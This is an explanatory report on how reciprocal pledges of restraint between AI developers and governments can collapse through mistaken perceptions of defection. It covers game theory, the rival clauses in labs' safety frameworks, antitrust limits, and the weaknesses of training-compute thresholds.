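# Trigger definitions and false perceptions of defection in reciprocal AI commitments

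## How a reciprocal AI pledge works and how it can fail by mistake

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI stated that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other AI laboratories follow comparable standards. As an example, it said that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that the company used this example to argue for common standards that would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to its rivals.

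A reciprocal pledge is a promise of restraint that binds one party only while a named rival keeps to the same or a comparable restraint. The parties may be companies or states, and the restraint may be a limit on how large a model they train. OpenAI's older post *Planning for AGI and beyond* already suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows, and that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

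Some people who would have to sign such a pledge doubt that a full stop is possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He does want developers to slow down, but a mutual slowdown has the same problem as a mutual pause. Each party has to judge from outside whether the other is keeping its word, and it can judge wrongly, so a pledge may collapse even though nobody cheated.

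### What a limit on training covers

Developers build a large AI model in two phases. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across a large body of data, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions slightly each time. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a model's hard-to-predict new abilities arise in this phase. The essay proposes common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

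Post-training is everything developers do to the pretrained model to draw out and direct those abilities. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. A pledge that covers only pretraining leaves this phase unrestricted, which is a large gap. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically increases capabilities without improving perplexity. He also notes that progress in methods can blur the line between pretraining and post-training.

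Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a customer. AI companies earn their revenue from inference, and a popular product keeps data centres busy day and night. Post-training also involves inference, because the model has to produce many attempts for software to score.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up this work. The total for one model is its training compute. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per weight for each piece of text, so a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion pieces of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is a total, while chip speed is measured in operations per second. 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

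Outsiders can see little of a training run. It takes place inside a building that may look like any other data centre, and it produces a file of numbers that the developer can keep to itself. According to an AFP report carried by Channels TV, Anthropic compared the problem to nuclear arms control and judged it harder, because a developer can conceal a training run much more easily than a state can conceal a missile silo, and would be strongly tempted to carry on in secret.

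Buying 100,000 chips doesn't reveal a violation either, because the same chips can be used for restricted training or for permitted work such as serving customers. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece by members of a research group that considers a global pause feasible, argues that large violations would be harder to hide. It grants that nobody may be able to detect one computer training a small model. But to go well beyond current frontier models, it argues, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that they were being used for something like lucrative inference.

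That is a fair argument about cheats, but it is less reassuring for honest parties. A large AI company that keeps its word really does run an enormous fleet of chips on lucrative inference, and it would have to convince the same sceptical world. The group proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models and allowing only chips designed for inference on approved models. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but only once the older chips are out of use.

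### One cycle of a pledge

Suppose two developers, A and B, each promise not to pretrain a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP as long as the other stays within that limit. Each reviews the evidence about the other every three months. These figures are illustrative. The pledge's trigger, the event that releases a party from its promise, is a pretraining run above 10²⁷ FLOP by the other party.

B then opens a data centre with 100,000 chips. A cannot look inside, but it learns from electricity records that the site draws full power around the clock. It also notices that B has announced no new model.

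A must now judge whether B is keeping its promise. B's chatbot may have become very popular, in which case the load is inference and B is complying. Or B may be three months into a training run that will cross the limit. A asks, and B answers that the site serves customers. B would say this in either case, so A's judgement depends largely on what its managers already think of B. Companies in the industry already face this kind of suspicion. The AFP report describes people in the industry and White House officials who see Anthropic's warnings as a strategy to slow rivals under the cover of safety concerns.

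Suppose A decides that B has cheated, when B was in fact serving customers. A responds by starting its own run above 10²⁷ FLOP. B sees an unprovoked breach, and is right that A is over the limit. B's promise no longer binds it, so it starts training too, and A's managers take B's run as proof that they were right about B. Within two or three reviews, both sides have abandoned a pledge that both wanted to keep.

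A can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real defection. Suppose B was training all along and A believed the story about the chatbot. B would then finish a model that A had promised not to match in a little under ten months.

### Why restraint can pay, and when it does not

Game theory has a standard model of this situation, the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the payoffs that most later work uses. In terms of the pledge, with A's payoff first, they are:

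| | B holds back | B trains beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A trains beyond the limit** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by training and 3 by holding back. If B trains, A gets 1 by training and 0 by holding back. Training is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both train and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

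When the game is repeated, a player who defects in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose A responds to any breach by training in every later round. If B keeps the pledge, it earns 3 in every round, a total of 3/(1 − *w*). If B cheats, it earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the pledge is at least as good for B when *w* is 1/2 or more.

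Axelrod called this condition the shadow of the future. It disappears if both players know which round is the last. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. An AI race may come close to this if developers believe that one more model will decide it. In its statement, OpenAI rejects the idea of a race with a sole winner and describes an ecosystem in which many companies succeed. A reciprocal pledge depends heavily on whether rivals believe that, because a race with one winner has a last round.

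Axelrod concluded that arms control agreements can be stable only if the parties detect violations soon enough. Under his payoffs, if B can train for *k* rounds before A responds, B collects 5 in each of them, and the pledge holds only if *w* to the power *k* is at least 1/2. With quarterly rounds, *w* must be at least 0.50 if A responds after one quarter, 0.71 after two quarters, and 0.84 after a full year. A developer that sees a one-in-four chance each quarter that the race will be over has a *w* of 0.75, so it would keep the pledge if breaches came to light within six months but cheat if they took nine.

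*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a breach that stays hidden for six months could reverse the order of the leaders.

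Whether these payoffs fit AI is debatable. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that surrenders human control. A developer that takes this seriously might prefer mutual restraint to a lead of its own. If its payoff for training while the rival holds back is 2 instead of 5, it no longer gains by cheating on a rival that holds back. But it still gets 0 if it alone holds back, so with these numbers it does better to train as soon as it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be training. Such a developer would never cheat out of greed, but it could still break the pledge if it misread the evidence.

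### False alarms and missed breaches

Axelrod's best-known result came from computer tournaments in which game theorists submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. This strategy does badly once players misread each other, but in his tournaments they could not, because each program received the other's true move. Defection was also fairly clear in his historical example, the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers on both sides often left the enemy's ration wagons alone, knowing that the enemy could shell theirs in return, and a shell on the supply road was hard to mistake for anything else.

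A party to an AI pledge has only an imperfect signal of whether its rival has complied. A breach is conduct that violates the pledge, whether or not anyone notices. A false alarm is a signal of breach when the rival has complied, and a missed breach is a signal of compliance when the rival has breached the pledge.

| | The rival complied | The rival committed a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal of breach** | False alarm | Correct alarm |
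| **Signal of compliance** | Correct reassurance | Missed breach |

A party can always reduce one of the two errors by accepting more of the other. Suppose A combines everything it knows about B into one suspicion score. The score averages 50 when B complies and 70 when B cheats, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A must choose the score at which it will treat B as a cheat.

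| A raises the alarm above | False alarms, when B complies | Missed breaches, when B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 31% | 7% |
| 60 | 16% | 16% |
| 65 | 7% | 31% |
| 70 | 2% | 50% |

Making detection stricter by lowering the alarm level moves A up the table. This catches more cheating but also leads to more false accusations against an honest rival.

Even an alarm level that looks balanced produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. If B cheats in 50 reviews out of 1,000 and A raises the alarm above 60, A will catch about 42 of the 50 breaches. A will also raise about 151 alarms over the 950 reviews in which B complied, so nearly four alarms in five will be wrong. If B never cheats, and chance affects each review separately, the probability of at least one false alarm in three years of quarterly reviews is 87%. If A never cheats either and B watches A in the same way, the probability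 that at least one wrongly accuses the other is 98%. A pledge that ended permanently at the first alarm would therefore be very unlikely to last three years, even between two honest parties.

This is in tension with Axelrod's advice on provocation. He had expected that players should be slow to anger, but his tournaments persuaded him that they should respond quickly, because a player who lets defections pass teaches the other side that it can gain by defecting. He recommended that the superpowers respond early and in moderation to each other's probes of an arms agreement. A prompt response teaches the lesson he describes if the probe is real, but if the alarm is false, the response is itself a breach.

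Only better evidence lowers both error rates at once. If A halved the scatter of its score from 10 to 5, each error rate would be about 2% at an alarm level of 60. The chance that A wrongly accuses an honest B at least once in three years would fall from 87% to 24%.

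## How existing AI pledges word the condition about rivals

The two developers in the example above had an exact trigger, a pretraining run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Real AI companies have published much looser conditions about their rivals, and many of their promises have no such condition. A promise is conditional if a rival dropping its safeguards would allow the company to do something it had promised not to do. If the company's duties would stay the same, the promise isn't reciprocal, even if several companies made it together.

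### OpenAI's clause on less careful developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could help cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model has "High" capability in one of these areas, meaning it would significantly increase an existing danger, OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. For "Critical" capability, which would create a new kind of danger, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development.

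The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's pledge deals with rivals. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

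OpenAI's condition is about rivals and applies to any frontier developer. The shorter summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the full text also covers a rival that merely develops one. Including development makes a mistake more likely, because a release is public, while OpenAI would have to infer from outside what a competitor is developing and how well the competitor protects it.

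OpenAI alone decides whether the condition is met. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The clause does not require OpenAI to ask the accused developer for a response, or to restore the old safeguards if the accusation turns out to be wrong.

The clause also differs from tit-for-tat in its purpose. OpenAI reasons that once a rival has released a dangerous system without good safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the total risk by less. It is not trying to punish the rival or change its behavior, and the rival may never have promised OpenAI anything.

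Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it appeared. OpenAI had anticipated the worry about a race to the bottom, and gives it as the reason for the duty to remain more protective than the rival. On paper, the duty limits such a race. If two companies had the same clause and each wrongly thought the other careless, they could not both lower their safeguards and both remain the more protective one.

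Someone would have to rank the two sets of safeguards, even though one company may be better at refusing dangerous requests and the other at protecting its weights from theft. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. If OpenAI's own standard is this loose, it is hard to tell when a rival's safeguards are comparable.

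Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, using any public evidence of how those companies safeguard their models. OpenAI does not require rigorous confirmation or public notice at this step, so a mistaken view of a competitor could influence a release without anyone outside the company learning of it.

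The clause dates from April 2025, in what seems to be the latest published version of the framework. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had determined on 7 August that its Astra models might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the update as still in progress. A rival that wants to know what would release OpenAI from its promises therefore has to rely on a text that OpenAI has said it will replace.

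OpenAI's actual restraint in August did not depend on what rivals did. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, citing security and alignment. It did not offer to continue the pause if others joined or threaten to end it if they didn't.

### Conditions about a rival's position

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in force since February 2026, contains a different sort of condition, which depends on how close a competitor is. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Even a careful competitor could therefore release Anthropic from restraint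 by catching up. Anthropic could also wrongly judge that the condition had been met if it overestimated a rival's progress, without suspecting the rival of cheating.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations across the field adopt similar ones. It does not specify how many organisations must do so or what counts as similar.

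### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic came closer to a reciprocal pledge in the strict sense. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The quoted offer specifies none of these, and the word "expect" makes it closer to a forecast than a promise.

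Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. If Anthropic had five relevant rivals and each were independently 80% likely to join a pause, the chance that all five would join would be about one in three.

Even if all five rivals joined and kept their word, having more rivals to check would make false alarms more common. At the 16% false alarm rate from the earlier example, each review would have a 58% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the five. A condition that every rival must meet is therefore hard to satisfy at the start and easy to misjudge as broken later.

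It is also unclear whether Anthropic would want to pause if everyone else did. A joint pause would remove Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would get ahead. But his November essay also argues that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and those reasons to continue would remain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei to say either that an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if it included all relevant parties, or that he would oppose even that. Without an answer, a rival deciding whether to stop first cannot tell whether Anthropic would stop too.

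### Promises that companies made in parallel

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. He named their goal "pacing the frontier", with a link to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and defined it as developing AI at a balanced rate, without halting training or technical progress. His steps do not have to come in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
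- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving the evaluators access and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to match the commitment. His promise leaves open what OpenAI may do if Anthropic later shuts its evaluators out, and the two companies have no agreed trigger for ending their parallel duties.

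These duties are already open to dispute. thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but thinks neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Suppose one company lets evaluators read its incident reports but not the code for a new training method. Even if both companies agree on those facts, the first company's managers may honestly consider the limit reasonable while the other's consider it a breach.

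Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made another set of parallel promises on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The signatories committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

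The accord is not reciprocal by the test above. Each company answers for its own models, and if one ignored its auditor, the other five would still be bound. This makes the accord hard to break by misunderstanding, but it also leaves the signatories with no joint response to a company that cheats. The audits would not easily support a stricter pledge later, either. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting quite different requirements.

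### Why the law favours parallel promises

American competition law gives companies a reason to avoid making their promises depend on one another. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but as Felstead explains, they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without considering its justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement.

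Felstead also considers a design in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. He finds this easier to defend in court. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product, which could look like a joint restraint.

A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and treble damages. The features that make a reciprocal pledge work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defection, would also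 help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Most of this problem would go away if Congress required all frontier developers to stop at specified capability levels, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with each other.

### What Washington and Beijing have offered

Governments could also make a reciprocal pledge with each other, but neither Washington's position nor Beijing's amounts to one. Alongside the accord, The Western Journal quotes a White House statement celebrating America for "once again pushing the technological frontier forward". The Associated Press reported Trump's promise not to hold the industry back in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

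Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" after the September summit between the two presidents, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Amodei welcomes the AI incident reporting line that the White House is setting up with China, and wants safety coordination to proceed while the United States keeps its export controls. These channels may help the two governments understand each other, but they don't commit either government to slow down if the other does.

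### Vague conditions and exact ones

A company that wants to leave a pledge can nearly always claim that a rival has fallen short if the pledge uses vague terms such as "comparable safeguards" and "near the frontier". Removing rivals from the condition doesn't solve this if the company still judges its own compliance. Tech Trenches makes that objection to the delay in pretraining that Anthropic announced in November. According to Tech Trenches, outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One of them is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario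 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate.

The usual objection to exact conditions is that they invite evasion. A company can satisfy the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, and its rivals then have no agreed ground for complaint. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game if they chose to. He adds that Anthropic has written one framework to comply with California's law but treats its separate scaling policy as the real one. OpenAI wants common standards with limits based partly on perplexity, but concedes that interpreting them will inevitably require some judgement.

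Exact and vague wording lead to different errors, so both sides have a point. Exact wording leads to missed breaches, since harmful conduct can fall just outside the definition. Vague wording leads to false alarms, and a company that wants to leave the pledge can use it as an excuse to claim a breach. The wording can be somewhat vaguer if an outsider judges whether a breach has occurred, because neither party can then declare the other in breach by itself.

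Amodei proposes something like this for American law. Diario TI reports that he would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and let regulators block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's proposal is less definite about who would decide. It leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

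## Training compute as the agreed line, and how better algorithms move it

People who want an exact limit on AI development usually propose limiting training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China that relies on such limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

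A developer can estimate training compute in advance and count it as training proceeds, so it can stop before crossing a compute limit, whereas it may learn that a model exceeds a capability limit only after building it. Governments can also track the chips used for frontier training, which takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

Scher and colleagues add that treaties often use numerical caps to prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because 150 kilotons is the same amount of energy in any year, while training with 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year as methods improve.

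### Counting the operations

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 of them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The total is 20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

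A rival might know the number of chips and the dates but have to guess the utilisation. At 30% utilisation the same chips would have done 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% they would have done 7.7 × 10²⁵. If the limit is 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has complied, but a rival that assumes 50% utilisation will conclude that it cheated.

Developers can also calculate the total from the model's design, using the six-operations rule of thumb. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that European guidance covers both methods. The two methods can give different totals. If a crash forces a developer to repeat a week of training, the chips do that week's work twice, while the calculation from the design stays the same.

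The measured compute of a training run also depends on how operations on lower-precision numbers are counted. Many chips can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a party might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half. Scher and colleagues settle this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. Without such a rule, two parties counting honestly could disagree by a factor of two about the same run.

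### Limits in law and in MIRI's draft

| Text | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the federal government | Issued in 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers have transparency and safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
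| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developers have transparency and safety duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| MIRI draft, all training | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, post-training | 10²³ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10²² | Training needs prior approval and monitoring | Proposal |

The American and European thresholds trigger extra scrutiny but don't cap training. A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in Europe takes on more duties but breaks no rule by doing so. It may also contest the presumption of systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Two rivals could use the same number in a pledge, but they would be turning it into a prohibition.

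MIRI's limits are low, and exceeding them is prohibited. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms. The separate post-training limit is mainly for models already trained above the maximum, many of which anyone can download and continue to train.

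The draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, which assumes they run at nearly peak speed. At that speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or four years at 50% utilisation. A small unmonitored cluster is therefore too slow for a prohibited run, as long as the limit isn't lowered.

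### How fast the same compute buys more

Researchers usually express progress in algorithmic efficiency as the factor *g* by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. A capability that takes *F* FLOP today will take *F*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The requirement falls tenfold when *g*ᵗ = 10, or after ln 10 / ln *g* years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely, partly because some measure frontier progress and others measure catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement in what leading developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly anyone can reproduce a leader's existing ability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on output from the leader's model.

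*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models, then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. Meta's Llama models come in families that share algorithms and data but differ in size, so differences within a family show the effect of compute alone. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, better methods added 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a *g* of about 6.

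This estimate is shaky because it is based on 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues get 9× if they follow the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates *g*, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed capability level falls each year. For each of several levels, the author fitted a line through the models that successively reached it with the least compute. The median of these lines gives a *g* of 16, and an average using the author's own weights gives about 60. Overall, the author expects 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

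The median is more trustworthy than the average because one capability level has an implausible rate of about 30,000× a year. That rate is so high partly because the level's line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 and one other model that a critic had singled out lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but expected the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model to fall about 13-fold within a year.

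Scher and colleagues' draft uses an older estimate of 3× a year, which covers only pretraining between 2012 and 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table shows how each rate would affect a pledge with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Fall in compute needed per year | What it describes | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after one year to match a 10²⁷ FLOP model |
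|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 6× | Frontier progress | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 10× | All training, best guess | 1 year | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 10 months | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 7 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

The catch-up rates matter most for abilities that a limit was supposed to keep out of reach. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so MIRI's draft, with its limit of 10²⁴, would have prohibited it. At a catch-up rate of 3× a year, an equally capable model would fit under that limit after about 15 months, or after about five months at 20×.

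The frontier estimate is more relevant to two leading developers who both stop at the limit. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if compute stayed fixed. A pledge that froze training compute might therefore only halve the speed of progress, even if everyone kept it.

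Progress could slow more than that, because the gains from better methods may depend on growing compute. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements behave like this, part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and a limit on compute would stop that part. But the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training, so they are weak evidence about what happens at 10²⁷ FLOP.

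Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past algorithmic advances and concluded that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This would help a pledge only if its compute limit also constrained experiments, because a developer that may not train one model above 10²⁷ FLOP can still run a hundred experiments at 10²⁵.

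### What the count misses

Two parties can agree on a compute threshold and still disagree about which operations count towards it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes computation that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that an AI model writes). Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights. Read literally, their definition excludes generating synthetic data, because the model that writes the data is only doing inference.

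Suppose B spends 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on generating data and 8 × 10²⁶ on training a model with it. The European count includes both, so B has used 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and broken a 10²⁷ limit. MIRI's count, read literally, includes only the training, which puts B under the limit. If A uses the European count and B uses MIRI's, A will see a breach that B doesn't, even if A has complete access to B's records. MIRI's draft would partly make up for leaving out data generation by giving inspectors access to the training data and requiring larger runs to use only approved techniques.

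Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Scher and colleagues and California all count it as training, but a developer could argue that the model's attempts at each task are inference. The amount of compute in dispute used to be small. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* says that post-training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most models in the data, though xAI's Grok 4 used a lot more.

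Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can make the compute count almost meaningless. Epoch AI's essay cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, using 3% of its training compute. The European guidelines add the original model's compute to that of the distilled one, according to Technology's Legal Edge. That works well when one company owns both models. If B distils a model available to it only through a rival's chatbot, B may not know how much compute went into the original, and A may not know that B distilled it.

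The EU is more lenient with companies that modify somebody else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the company could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties. MIRI's draft would allow only 10²³ FLOP for post-training an existing model, about a hundredth as much.

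Training compute excludes inference, the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions, such as its chain-of-thought reasoning. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a benchmark index with reasoning and 41 without it. A developer could therefore raise a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer, without increasing its training compute. Scher and colleagues recognise that new methods which make much better use of inference would threaten their agreement, but they avoid limiting inference because that would require more invasive controls.

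### Whether compute is still worth using

These gaps are part of the case against compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and fast-changing, and thinks that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which capabilities will appear at which scale.

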